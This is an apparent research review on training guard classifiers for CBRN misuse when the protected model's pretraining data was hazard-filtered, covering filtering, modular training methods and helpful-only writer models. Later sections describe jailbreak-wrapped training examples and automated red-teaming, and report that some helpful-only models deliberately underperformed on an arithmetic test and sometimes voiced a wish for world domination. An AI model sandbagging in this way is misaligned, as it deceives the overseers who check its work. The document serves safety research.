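# Finding hazardous training examples for a guard classifier when the model it protects lacks the knowledge to write them

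## The problem and the examples that go missing

A guard classifier, or guard, is a separate model that scores the requests people send to a language model, its answers, or both, and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Developers use guards to stop serious misuse, such as help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They train the guard on examples of dangerous and harmless text, which they usually have a language model write because collecting examples by hand is slow and expensive.

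Another safeguard, pretraining data filtering, is applied before training begins. The developer removes documents about the hazard from the training text so that the model never learns the subject. The following sections use the term "hazard-filtered generator" for a deployed language model that lacks most or all of the dangerous knowledge because of this filtering.

Filtering hazardous material out of a model's training data makes it harder to train a guard classifier for that model. A model that never learned about a weapon cannot write a realistic explanation of one, and without such explanations the guard has little to learn from. The examples then have to come from an unfiltered model that the developer keeps in-house, subject experts, red teams (people whom a developer asks to attack its system), the published literature, or the documents that the filter removed.

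### What a guard reads and how it learns

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two guard classifiers that Anthropic built for its Claude models. The input classifier checks everything the user has sent. The output classifier checks only the answer, as the model produces it. After each token (a word or a piece of one), it estimates the probability that the finished answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off once that estimate passes a threshold. Because the output classifier doesn't receive the request, a user could try to evade it by asking for an answer in a private code that looks innocent on its own. Sharma and colleagues therefore train the input classifier to block requests that try to set up such a code.

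Both guards are language models that the team fine-tuned on labelled examples. For the output classifier, each example is a complete answer with tokens $t_1$ to $t_T$ and one label $y$, harmful or not. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

The sum runs over every prefix of the answer, from the first token alone to the whole text. For each prefix, it penalises the classifier for predictions that differ from the full answer's label, using binary cross-entropy (the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions). The term in front is the ordinary language-modelling loss, included with weight $\lambda$ to stabilise training. This kind of guard needs whole answers to train on, and they must look realistic from the first line because the guard learns from that line too.

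A conventional classifier is not given the written policy it enforces. It has to infer the policy from what the examples marked unsafe have in common and how they differ from the rest, as OpenAI explains in its introduction to gpt-oss-safeguard. If a kind of hazard is missing from the examples, nothing else in the training covers it. gpt-oss-safeguard instead reads a written policy each time it is used, so it depends less on examples, though a model presumably still needs some knowledge of weapons to apply a policy on weapons.

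A good guard has high recall (the share of hazardous items it catches) and a low false-positive rate (the share of harmless items it wrongly flags). In automated tests by Sharma and colleagues, the guarded system refused more than 95% of attempts to trick it into hazardous answers, compared with 14% without the guards. Refusals on ordinary Claude traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. The team could use a model that had the hazardous knowledge and would write it down.

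### What filtering removes, and why a guard may still be needed

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the fuller public accounts of a pretraining filter. The team worked with biology that is close to weapons knowledge but not itself dangerous. A program checks every document for a list of technical terms and sends any document with two or more of them to a small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, which decides whether to keep it. A stricter version skips the classifier and deletes every document the word list catches, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The team then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining documents. On a test in which the model rates each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance, and they showed no apparent loss on subjects outside biology.

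Filtering does not always work this well. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025), it reduced a model's above-chance score on a test of hazardous knowledge by only about a third. A guard still has to catch whatever survives the filter.

Users can also bring the missing knowledge with them. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested their models on the questions with and without the abstracts. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstracts, so a filtered model can still read and use text that someone pastes in or a search tool returns. O'Brien and colleagues note that somebody who can search for the hazardous text could simply read it, so the model may add little. That seems right for plain retrieval, but less so for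 a user who has found a paper he doesn't understand and wants it explained. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, expect their own method of removing knowledge to have the same weakness, and present the method as one layer of protection among several.

Fine-tuning on the right texts can also restore the knowledge. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) had to actively suppress medical knowledge during pretraining to make it more than twenty times as hard to re-teach to a one-billion-parameter model as it was after filtering alone. This matters less for guards, since a person who retrains a private copy of a model can also run it without a guard.

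The protected model's ignorance may even make the guard's job easier. Rathi and Radford (2026) argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that an advanced model without the knowledge would have to work through a hazardous task at length in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, giving a guard more text to examine. However, the guard still has to have learned what such reasoning looks like.

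### Four kinds of material

A guard's training set needs hazardous requests, hazardous answers, near-misses and correct labels. A near-miss is a harmless example that closely resembles a hazardous one, and it teaches the guard where the boundary lies. We can only reason here about how much of this a hazard-filtered generator could supply, because neither O'Brien and colleagues nor Rathi and Radford trained a guard on what their filtered models wrote.

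Refusal is a separate obstacle from missing knowledge. An ordinary chat model declines to write about weapons, so developers use a helpful-only model, which is trained to comply even with harmful requests. A helpful-only version of a filtered model would also comply, but it would write nonsense because it lacks the knowledge.

**Hazardous requests** are the easiest of the four to write. Given the name of a category, such as the purchase of restricted chemicals, a filtered model can write many requests for help with it. It can also translate them, rephrase them and recast them as role-play, all without knowing chemistry. But most of these will be questions that someone who knows only the category name would ask. Sharma and colleagues argue that a model gives a non-expert serious help only if it answers the large majority of the distinct questions that come up along the way. Many of those questions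 concern one step of a process and need not mention a weapon, so a model has to know the steps to write them.

A model that lacks hazardous knowledge cannot write detailed hazardous answers. Rathi and Radford found a similar limit when they removed medicine from their models' training data. They put common health questions to models of 1.8 billion parameters and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the replies. With the more thorough of their filtering methods, the replies were correct about a tenth as often as an unfiltered model's, and about four times less coherent and relevant. When prompted with medical words, the filtered models repeated them but almost always misused them. Asked how to tell a cold from Covid, one model took "cold" to mean low temperature.

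Fluent but wrong answers may well be useful, to some degree, for training a guard. The guard has to recognise the kind of text, and wrong instructions might share the vocabulary and layout of right ones. Text that keeps returning to a single word or drifts onto another subject is less likely to help, because the guard could learn to flag incoherence and then let a competent answer through.

Writing **near-misses** takes knowledge of both the harmful and the harmless side of the boundary. Sharma and colleagues generate their examples from a written list of harmful and harmless categories, and report that spelling out the harmless ones is essential for limiting over-refusal. A filtered model can still write general harmless material, such as explanations of school chemistry. The difficult near-misses are closer to the boundary, such as a vaccine researcher's legitimate question that shares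 nearly all its terms with a dangerous one, and filters tend to remove the texts that would teach a model about them. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately chose to remove too much rather than too little. In the last phase of training, where they compared two versions of their filter, the word list alone removed 9.36% of documents and the version with a classifier removed 4.96%, which means the classifier labelled nearly half of what the word list had caught as harmless. Rathi and Radford's models also lost a little of their knowledge of biology, which is closely related to the subject that was removed.

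Developers often get **correct labels** without reading the examples. If they told the writer model, meaning whichever model writes the examples, to write a harmful answer, they label the result harmful. This works as long as the model can do what it was told. A filtered model asked for a hazardous answer will produce something harmless, which then enters the training set labeled as harmful. These errors would be concentrated in the detailed material that the guard most needs to learn, and checking for them afterwards takes a reader who knows the subject.

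The pretraining filters also needed labels from a knowledgeable source. Chen and colleagues found no labelled documents to test their classifiers on, so they had a helpful-only Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the harmful ones. Rathi and Radford say the models that supplied their labels were far more capable than the models they were training, and they expect such a gap to become harder to find as the trained models grow.

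### What a filtered model can still tell apart

Rathi and Radford also come closest to measuring what a filtered model can contribute as a judge of text. They used medicine as a stand-in because they could not train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities. Their models range from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Some learned from data without the documents that a classifier had marked as medical. For others, the filter removed individual medical tokens from the training signal and kept the rest of the document. Token filtering weakened the models on medical text far more than document filtering did. An unfiltered model needed roughly one seven-thousandth of the training compute to match the largest token-filtered model on medical text, compared with about one-thirtieth for document filtering.

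Rathi and Radford used linear probes to test what the models could still recognise. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations to make a distinction. If the probe succeeds, the model represents that distinction in an accessible form, even if the distinction never appears in its answers.

Probes on filtered models were only marginally worse than probes on unfiltered ones at identifying medical tokens. The small token-filtered models lagged somewhat, but the gap closed as the models grew. Refusal training gave a result in the same direction. The largest models were trained to decline health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with medical tokens blanked out then declined new health questions at twice the rate of the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in other refusals. The document-filtered model learned the distinction poorly and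 refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

A model can recognise a subject it was never taught. Rathi and Radford suggest that this is because it only has to separate the kind of text it has trained on from the kind it hasn't, so medical language stands out as unfamiliar.

If that is the mechanism, it should fail when both sides of the distinction are unfamiliar. Rathi and Radford tested this by fitting probes to separate texts on neurology from texts on infectious disease, both taken from medRxiv, a server for medical preprints. The probes separated either subfield from non-medical text about equally well for every model, but they were substantially worse at separating the two subfields from each other for the token-filtered models than for the unfiltered baseline. Rathi and Radford conclude that filtering rules out fine-grained control over several removed domains at once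 but still allows plain refusal.

A filtered model can therefore identify a request's topic but can't grade how hazardous the request is within that topic. It could separate requests that touch on virology from those that don't. A guard trained on those labels would have good recall but a very high false-positive rate, because it would treat a student's question about vaccines like a request for a weapon. A guard built from the filtered model itself, or one that reads its activations, would presumably have the same weakness.

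The result is limited in two ways. The subfield test used only the smallest models, of 61 million parameters, and the gap between subfields might shrink in larger models, as the gap on the medical/non-medical question did. The document-filtered models also did not share the weakness, and Rathi and Radford's counts suggest why. Only about 23% of all documents contained no medical tokens, so a filter that removes only the mainly medical documents leaves a good deal of medicine in the rest. This matters because O'Brien and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both filtered whole documents. A model's ability to grade a subject plausibly depends on how much material on it remains in the training data. If so, more thorough filtering makes a model less useful as a judge.

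Neurology and infectious disease are also an imperfect stand-in for hazard and near-miss. They are broad fields with quite different vocabularies, and a model that cannot separate them is unlikely to manage the finer distinctions a guard has to draw. But a developer with a very precise filter might leave most near-misses in the training data. Hazards would then be unfamiliar to the model and near-misses familiar, and filtered models are good at telling unfamiliar text from familiar text. The over-removal that O'Brien and colleagues chose to accept suggests that current filters are some way short of that precision.

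Finally, the probes also had to learn from labels, and those labels came from models that knew medicine. A developer can draw out a filtered model's sense of the topic, but needs some labelled data to do it.

A classifier can sometimes learn well from poor labels. In another experiment, Rathi and Radford had a very small classifier label text, then trained a larger one on those labels. The larger classifier ended up better than the small one when the labels applied to tokens, but worse when they applied to whole documents. Guards like those of Sharma and colleagues learn from one label per answer, which is closer to the whole-document case. The small classifier was also weak because of its size, not because anyone had removed medicine from its training text, so its mistakes were probably more scattered than a filtered model's would be.

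### How common the situation is in 2026

Rathi and Radford write that most frontier laboratories do some basic filtering of training data for safety. Fewer say that they filter for CBRN specifically. OpenAI says it did so for gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights it released publicly in August 2025. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI reused the CBRN filters from GPT-4o to remove harmful content from the pretraining data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's study of how far an attacker could push gpt-oss, adds that the company cut several biology datasets to about half. Anthropic has published the experiment by Chen and colleagues, but that doesn't establish whether it filters the training data for the models it sells. Filtering is the usual safeguard for models of biological sequences. *The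 Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives the examples of Evo 2, trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (which include animals, plants and fungi), and ESM3-open, trained without a large set of viral proteins.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much hazardous knowledge any filtered language model lacks. O'Brien and colleagues looked at what frontier developers had disclosed by 2025 and found no precise account of what they filtered, how much they filtered, or how they checked that the filtering had worked.

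Developers of the most capable models mostly assume that the model has, or may have, the hazardous knowledge, and protect it with a guard classifier. Anthropic tightened its protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain CBRN weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent. The data section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers OpenAI's current flagship, mentions filtering to reduce personal information but no CBRN filter, and the card describes classifiers as an additional safeguard in production. OpenAI's summary of Astra's training content, published under the EU's AI Act, describes the text only as "curated and filtered for quality and safety", which may or may not include a CBRN filter. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also treats CBRN capability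 as something to measure in a finished model.

So, as far as developers' own documents show, it is still uncommon for a widely used general model to know nothing of the hazard and need a guard anyway. Open-weight models come closest to this case. OpenAI's card for gpt-oss warns that companies deploying the model may need to add their own safeguards to match the protections around OpenAI's hosted models. A company that wants a CBRN guard then starts with a model whose training data OpenAI filtered for hazardous CBRN content.

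## Obtaining an unfiltered model to write the examples

A developer whose own model cannot write hazardous examples can have another model write them. That model needs the hazardous knowledge and training to comply with requests for it. To get a model with the knowledge, the developer can use an older unfiltered model or another developer's open-weight model, train a second model without filtering, train the filtered model further, or do a single training run that produces one version with the knowledge and one without.

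### Models that already exist

A laboratory that began filtering recently still has its earlier, unfiltered models. Using one requires no new pretraining, and the laboratory may have kept a helpful-only version from past safety tests, like the one that wrote test documents for Chen and colleagues. However, an older model is usually less capable than the generator, so its answers may contain mistakes or skip steps where a current model's would not. This gap grows each year if the laboratory filters every new model.

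A company that never had an unfiltered model can download one. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports how three recent open-weight models scored on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of dual-use biology that researchers treat as a safe stand-in for weapons knowledge. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 83.2%, Intern-S2 83.4% and Gemma 4 78.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. On the matching cybersecurity test, the three scored between 50.8% and 58.9%.

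For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues trained their own 6.9-billion-parameter models only until they reached about 50% on WMDP-Bio. The two teams may have run the test differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a small developer would get a more knowledgeable model by downloading one than by training an unfiltered version of its own. But a multiple-choice score only shows that a model can pick out the right answer. Writing a long, correct explanation is harder, and a developer would have to check that separately.

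The developer also cannot control what an outside model was trained on. OpenAI filtered the training data of gpt-oss, and other developers may filter without saying so. If more of them do, fewer unfiltered models will be available. Another problem for the largest laboratories is that open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues put the lag at six to twelve months.

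### A second training run

The most direct solution is to train the generator again without the filter. The second model has the same architecture and almost the same training data as the first, so it should write in much the same way and differ mainly in its knowledge of the hazard. However, training it costs as much as training the first. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) calls separate runs for separate sets of capabilities prohibitively expensive at the scale of frontier models.

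The writer can be smaller than the generator. With half the parameters and half the training text, it would take a quarter of the compute to train. But results from Roland and colleagues suggest that a developer can't shrink the writer very far. They trained filtered and unfiltered models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that the gap between them on the removed subjects widened as the models grew. They suggest that small models improve on any subject mostly by learning general patterns of language, which filtered models learn too, and that only larger models learn much that is specific to the subject. If that is right, a very small unfiltered writer would know little more about the removed subjects than a filtered one. The widening gap also means that a larger generator loses more from filtering, so its developer has more need for a separate writer.

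### Teaching the filtered model what it missed

A developer could instead copy the filtered model and train the copy on hazardous text. O'Brien and colleagues ran this experiment to find out whether an attacker could restore the missing knowledge. Their filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. Safeguards added after pretraining withstood less than a tenth as much training. This resistance helps a developer who releases the weights, but it also means that the developer can't count on a short course of training to produce a model that writes good examples.

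The 300 million tokens are equal to about 0.05% of the 550 billion used in pretraining. Two smaller experiments suggest that the amount of text is what matters. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues removed biology articles from Wikipedia and trained models of 254 million parameters on the rest. They then trained these filtered models on an equal mixture of biology and other text. The models needed 85 to 92 million tokens of biology to predict biology text as well as an unfiltered model, which is roughly two-thirds of the approximately 137 million tokens of biology in the full dataset.

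Roland and colleagues had better results when they supplied everything the filter had taken out. They trained an 800-million-parameter model on general text, copied it, and trained each copy on about 40 million tokens of one missing subject, such as virology, mixed with general text to stop the model forgetting the rest. The copies ended up about as good at their subject as models that had seen it throughout pretraining. The same was true when the team trained only a low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights that leaves the original model unchanged. Performance generally fell when more than one adapter was active, so a developer might need a separate adapter to write the examples for each hazard.

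So a developer who kept the removed documents is much better off than an attacker with a small sample. If the documents that O'Brien and colleagues' strict filter removed were of average length, they held about 47 billion tokens, more than 150 times what the team used in its attack. Most of that text is ordinary biology, which the model writing the examples also needs. A company that downloaded a filtered model usually won't have the removed documents and would have to build a replacement from published literature.

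Even with enough text, this approach may not work. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that models learn facts less well from later training than from pretraining. If a developer actively suppresses a subject during pretraining, as Glarou and Jaggi did, teaching the model that subject again becomes far harder for anyone, including the developer.

### Two versions from one run

The remaining methods try to keep hazardous knowledge in a part of the network that the developer can remove. The complete model could then write examples while the public uses the reduced one.

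Selective gradient masking (SGTM), which Shilov and colleagues introduced in December 2025, reserves a small part of the network for the hazard before training starts. In their Wikipedia experiment, with biology in the role of the hazard, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each layer. Training then depends on how the developer has labelled each text:

1. Text labelled hazardous passes through the whole network, but training discards every update it would make outside the reserved part.
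2. For text labelled harmless, training switches the reserved part off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.
3. Unlabelled text updates the whole network as usual.

At the end, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero. The third rule matters because labelling always misses some hazardous text. Once the reserved parameters have begun to specialise, the missed text mostly updates them too, so the method tolerates labelling errors better than filtering does.

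With the default settings, the model just before deletion is a poor choice for writing the examples, even though it needs no extra training. An appendix to *Beyond Data Filtering* shows that it predicted biology text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 85% less compute. The restriction that keeps biology out of the rest of the network also prevents the model from learning it well.

Shilov and colleagues then loosened the restriction. They reserved 256 hidden units instead of 64 and let biology text update two shared components, the word embeddings and the output weights of each layer's feed-forward block. Before deletion, the model's shortfall in biology fell from 85% to 30%. After deletion, however, the model kept more biology, with a shortfall of 88%, compared with 99% under the default settings and 95% for ordinary filtering. A developer who wants a better writer from SGTM must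 therefore accept a generator that knows more about the hazard.

GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which Roland and colleagues published in July 2026, gives each subject its own removable module. Every layer keeps a large core block and gains several small ones. Text on a given subject runs through the core and that subject's module. It always updates the module, but updates the core only with a probability that the developer sets. General text runs through the core and occasionally through one randomly chosen module, so that the core works with or without a module. After training, the developer switches on the modules each use requires.

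The team measured the results with a compute ratio, which compares each model with a baseline trained on all the data. For a given subject,

$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{s(e_{\text{model}})}{s(e_{\text{baseline}})}$$

Here $e_{\text{model}}$ and $e_{\text{baseline}}$ are the two models' final prediction errors on that subject. The function $s$ converts an error into the training step at which the baseline reached it, which the team reads from a curve fitted to the baseline's progress. A ratio of 0.6 means that the model predicts the subject as well as the baseline did 60% of the way through training. The model that writes the examples should have a ratio near 1 on the hazard, while the hazard-filtered generator should have a low one.

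In a first test on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on topics whose module was on and 0.77 on topics whose module was off. Separately filtered models scored 0.96 and 0.78. Even the removed topics scored high, presumably because all the stories share most of their vocabulary and grammar.

The more realistic test used an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialised code. GRAM again nearly matched separately filtered models, both on the subjects it kept and on those it removed. Switching on all four modules at once did not weaken any of them, although the team had never trained the model that way. One model could therefore write examples for several hazards, which the adapters could not do reliably.

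GRAM's results also stayed close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The evidence is weaker for the largest models, which the team trained once each instead of three times. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM scored suspiciously high on virology, the subject it kept, and the team attributes this to its choice of settings.

Roland and colleagues report a fivefold saving over filtering because they wanted five versions of the model, one with general knowledge only and four with one extra subject each. Filtering needs a separate training run for each version, while GRAM produces all five in one run. A developer who only wants a writer and a generator needs two versions, so the saving is twofold.

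GRAM involves a milder form of SGTM's compromise. When subject text never updated the core in the stories test, the scores were 0.88 on retained topics and 0.69 on removed topics. When subject text always updated the core, they rose to 1.04 and 0.89. GRAM's worst writer is still far better than SGTM's default one. Module size may explain part of the difference, since a GRAM module is about a tenth as wide as the core block, while SGTM reserved less than 2% of each layer's hidden units. The tests also differ, and stories are an easier subject than biology.

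### Separating the knowledge after training

SGTM and GRAM require the developer to train a model from scratch. REX (Jin et al., October 2026) starts with a finished model that already has the hazardous knowledge. It works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them.

Jin and colleagues first count how often the router picks each expert for hazardous text and for general text. In every layer, they copy the eight experts whose counts differ most and weaken the originals. They then continue training, with hazardous text updating only the copies and general text updating only the original experts. Extra terms in the training loss push the router to send hazardous tokens to the copies. Finally, they remove the copies and clean up the remaining model with RMU, an existing unlearning method that scrambles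 a model's internal response to hazardous text.

On Qwen3.5, this lowered the WMDP-Bio score from 83.2% to 32.4%. Putting the copied experts back raised it to 80.8%. The team then fine-tuned the complete model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, excluding life-science material. After that, the model scored 81.7% with the copied experts and 42.8% without them.

Separation was less clean on Intern-S2. The complete model scored 61.9% after the clean-up, down from 83.4% originally, and fine-tuning raised it to 78.6%. The same fine-tuning raised the reduced model to 55.0%, so it would probably still need a guard for biology.

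A developer can use REX only if it already has an unfiltered model, so REX does not solve the problem of finding a writer. That original model could write the examples, and in every test it scored at least as well on the hazard as the recombined version. REX lets the developer make a public model without the knowledge while keeping the original. A developer that has not yet committed to filtering could choose REX for this reason, though the public model would probably know more about the hazard than a thoroughly filtered one.

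### The cost of each route for one model

A standard estimate puts the compute for training at $6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$, in floating-point operations (FLOP). For the filtered model of O'Brien and colleagues, that gives

$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^{9}) \times (550 \times 10^{9}) \approx 2.3 \times 10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

The table applies the same estimate to each route and shows what a developer would pay on top of that run.

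| Route to a writer | Extra training tokens | Extra compute (FLOP) | Share of the original run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older or outside model | none | 0 | 0% |
| Second full run | 550 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 100% |
| Second run, half the size and half the text | 275 billion | 5.7 × 10²¹ | 25% |
| Further training on 300 million hazardous tokens | 300 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 0.05% |
| Further training on all removed documents | about 47 billion | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 8.5% |
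| SGTM, default settings | – | about 1.2 × 10²¹ | about 5% |
| GRAM | – | close to 0 | close to 0% |
| REX | 273 million | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | 0.05% |

A few of these rows rest on assumptions. The figure for all removed documents is based on their being of average length, and it would double if an equal amount of general text were mixed in. SGTM needs no second run, but with default settings it left the model about 5% behind on general knowledge, so the table shows the compute needed to make that up. The REX row is based on the token count from the Qwen3.5 biology experiment and excludes the clean-up. It is for a hypothetical mixture-of-experts model that uses 6.9 billion parameters per token, because REX would not work on the model that O'Brien and colleagues trained.

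The shortest course of further training takes about a fifteenth of the compute that O'Brien and colleagues used to run their filter's classifier. But their models resisted that amount of training, so it may achieve very little. Training on all the removed documents takes over 150 times more compute, which is still less than a tenth of what a second run would take. That looks like the best use of compute for a laboratory that has already filtered a model and has no suitable older one. GRAM takes even less, but the laboratory has to choose it before pretraining, and nobody has shown that it works in a frontier model.

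### Making the writer comply

A writer model must also comply when asked for the hazardous information it has learned. Researchers examined five helpful-only models and found that helpful-only training often achieves this imperfectly. Three were versions of Claude (Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5). The other two were Jinx, a retrained Qwen3, and a version of Qwen3.5 with the internal signal that triggers refusals removed.

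The helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 still often refused harmful requests, and Opus 4.5 sometimes did. These refusals leave gaps in the guard's training set, probably around the most dangerous material. They also cause wrong labels if nobody reads the answers before labelling them. Sonnet 4.5 and Jinx often expressed regret when asked about a harmful answer they had just given, which could cause trouble if the developer wants the model to revise or extend its own work.

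Most of the models also kept helping with harmful requests when explicitly instructed to refuse, although they followed other instructions. This does not matter when the model is writing hazardous answers, but it is a problem if the developer also wants it to write refusals as harmless replies to the same requests.

Other side effects are harder to notice. Most of the models went along with users' delusions, so a writer model might accept an impossible request and invent an answer instead of pointing out the mistake. When the models were given a goal that a high score on arithmetic problems would endanger, the helpful-only Opus 4.5 deliberately did badly much more often than the ordinary version. Nobody has reported a writer model doing this on guard examples, but probably only an expert would spot it. Jinx sometimes answered harmless questions with dangerous advice or a wish for world domination.

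The researchers then trained their own helpful-only models, starting from Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. Simple compliance training, with mathematics problems mixed in to preserve general ability, reproduced many of the same faults. Starting from a base model, which has only been pretrained, did not avoid them. Some base models often refused harmful requests after instruction training on only harmless mathematics, and compliance training often caused more misbehavior in base models than in finished chat models. A model writing the examples would therefore need this work too, even if it came fresh from a second pretraining run.

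The researchers addressed these problems by teaching the model a consistent character. They wrote a description of how a helpful-only model should behave and trained their models on questions and answers about it. In a second version, they added artificial documents based on the description. Both versions still complied with harmful requests, but they expressed less regret, misbehaved less and were better at following an instruction to refuse. They still tended to agree with delusional users. The version with artificial documents also did badly on purpose more often in the arithmetic test, so the simpler version may be the better choice for writing the examples, where errors are hard to check.

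Compliance training also complicates the single-run methods. Roland and colleagues don't know whether later training would preserve the separation between GRAM's modules and its core. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned their complete model and found that most of the separation survived, but they used ordinary instructions, not harmful ones. If compliance training changes the parts that the writer shares with the public model, it could weaken the public model's refusals. The developer can avoid this by training a separate copy of the complete model as the writer. This takes little extra compute, but the developer then has to store and guard a second full set of weights that contains the hazardous knowledge and has been trained to share it.

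## Generating a training set with an unfiltered model

A developer with a knowledgeable and compliant writer model still has to turn its output into a training set. The best-documented method for CBRN hazards is the one Sharma and colleagues published in January 2025 for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, although they left out some details to protect the system. Two 2026 projects adapted the method in different ways.

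### From a list of categories to labelled examples

The process starts with the written list of harmful and harmless categories, which Sharma and colleagues call a constitution. They print the one they used for chemical weapons. Its short list of harmful categories covers acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering a set of banned chemicals, as defined in an international treaty, and evading the controls on their sale. The harmless list is much longer, with dozens of ordinary chemistry topics such as medicines, cooking and batteries, and many topics unrelated to chemistry.

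A person can write such a list without a model, so filtering is not a problem at this step. A much more detailed list would be harder to write, because its author would have to know which activities the broad headings cover.

Next, a helpful-only model writes requests that cover the categories, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Filtering hazardous material out of the model's training data would cause the most trouble at this step, because the model couldn't write the harmful answers.

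Another prompted model then removes accidental refusals. Sharma and colleagues also advise removing off-topic answers, since both kinds of mistake can weaken the guard. A filtered model could do this checking, because recognising a refusal requires no knowledge of chemistry. But if a filtered model wrote the answers, the check would miss confident ones full of misused terms, because they are neither refusals nor off-topic. The team does not report checking whether the training answers were scientifically correct.

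The pipeline then uses models to create variants of the examples by translating and paraphrasing them, adding different system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), and wrapping them in known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Some variants combine several of these changes. Each keeps the original example's label, on the assumption that the meaning has not changed. A filtered model could do most of this rewording, though it might garble technical terms.

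Checking that a reworded question keeps its meaning is harder. When Sharma and colleagues reworded questions for their tests, they gave both versions to a helpful-only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and discarded any rewording whose answer didn't overlap enough with the original's. A filtered model would answer both versions badly, so comparing its answers would reveal little.

The team also adds harmless requests and answers that it collected from outside contractors rather than Claude's users. This step does not depend on the writer model.

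In an optional automated red-teaming step, a helpful-only model reads descriptions of known jailbreaks and writes new ones, first outlining a conversation and then filling in each turn. The pipeline keeps an attack only if it draws a harmful answer from the target model. A hazard-filtered target has little harmful knowledge, so nearly every attack would fail and the step would produce almost no data. The developer would have to aim the attacks at an unfiltered model instead.

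### What the harmless examples contribute

Sharma and colleagues tested the value of the harmless categories by retraining their guards without the examples generated from those categories, keeping only the contractors' harmless text. Including the generated examples raised robustness by over 40%, where robustness is the share of attacks a guard catches while its false positives stay within a fixed limit. Better harmless examples help because a guard that confuses harmless chemistry with harmful chemistry needs a high threshold to stay within that limit, and so it misses more attacks.

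The team then removed one group of harmless categories at a time: everyday chemistry, harmless topics outside chemistry, and harmful topics outside chemistry, such as computer viruses. The last group counts as harmless here because the guard is meant to block only chemical weapons. Removing any group made the guards worse, especially the output classifier, and no single group mattered most to both guards. A model filtered only for chemical weapons could write most of this material.

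Few of these categories are near-misses, however. Most of the chemistry is at school level or concerns consumer products, so the 40% gain doesn't measure what near-misses add. The evidence on near-misses comes from automated red teaming and is less encouraging. To balance the generated attacks, the team added a similar number of harmless questions about dangerous subjects, such as whether international law bans a type of weapon. Attacks and questions together generally made up less than 2% of the training data. They improved the first system, which outsiders attacked in a bug bounty, but the team left them out of the second because preliminary experiments had shown that the supposedly harmless questions were too similar to the harmful categories and made the training data noisier.

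Many of the attacks got the target model to produce harmful text that didn't answer the original question, and training on them made the guard worse. The team then kept an attack only if the target's response overlapped with a helpful-only model's answer to that question.

A near-miss can share vocabulary with a hazardous example, but its label has to be clearly right. If an item could reasonably get either label, the guard ends up training on contradictory labels for similar text.

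Guards built on Claude 3.5 Haiku caught substantially more attacks when Sharma and colleagues trained them on larger shares of the data. Using more kinds of rewording generally helped too, although they tested this with only a quarter of the training text. A developer with few hazardous examples can therefore get more training data from them by rewording them. But rewording can't add hazards that the original examples left out, because even a hundred translations of one answer all describe the same steps.

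The guard also needs a starting model. Sharma and colleagues got the best results from a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had only been pretrained. They suggest that chat training instills a notion of harm that can conflict with the constitution. A laboratory that filters all its models would have to start from one that lacks the hazardous knowledge, and the experiments don't show how much that would weaken the guard.

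### What the test results measure

The first system refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, far too much for a commercial product. The team then lengthened the harmless list, reset the thresholds and added more kinds of rewording. Together, these changes cut the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic to about 1.74% under the same CBRN constitution, so the gain is not due to the data alone.

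The refusal rates of more than 95% with the guards and 14% without them come from the chemical-weapons version of the improved system. Sharma and colleagues disguised ten questions about chemical weapons with combinations of jailbreaks and kept only the disguised versions that drew a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. They then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with and without the guards, on 5,681 held-out attempts that used techniques not in the training data.

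An attack counted as successful only if the answer covered at least two harmful topics and roughly a quarter of those that a helpful-only model usually covered. A grading model also had to classify the answer as responding to the question. The 0.38 percentage point rise in refusals was measured on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude conversations. Few of these would have involved advanced chemistry, where false positives were much more common.

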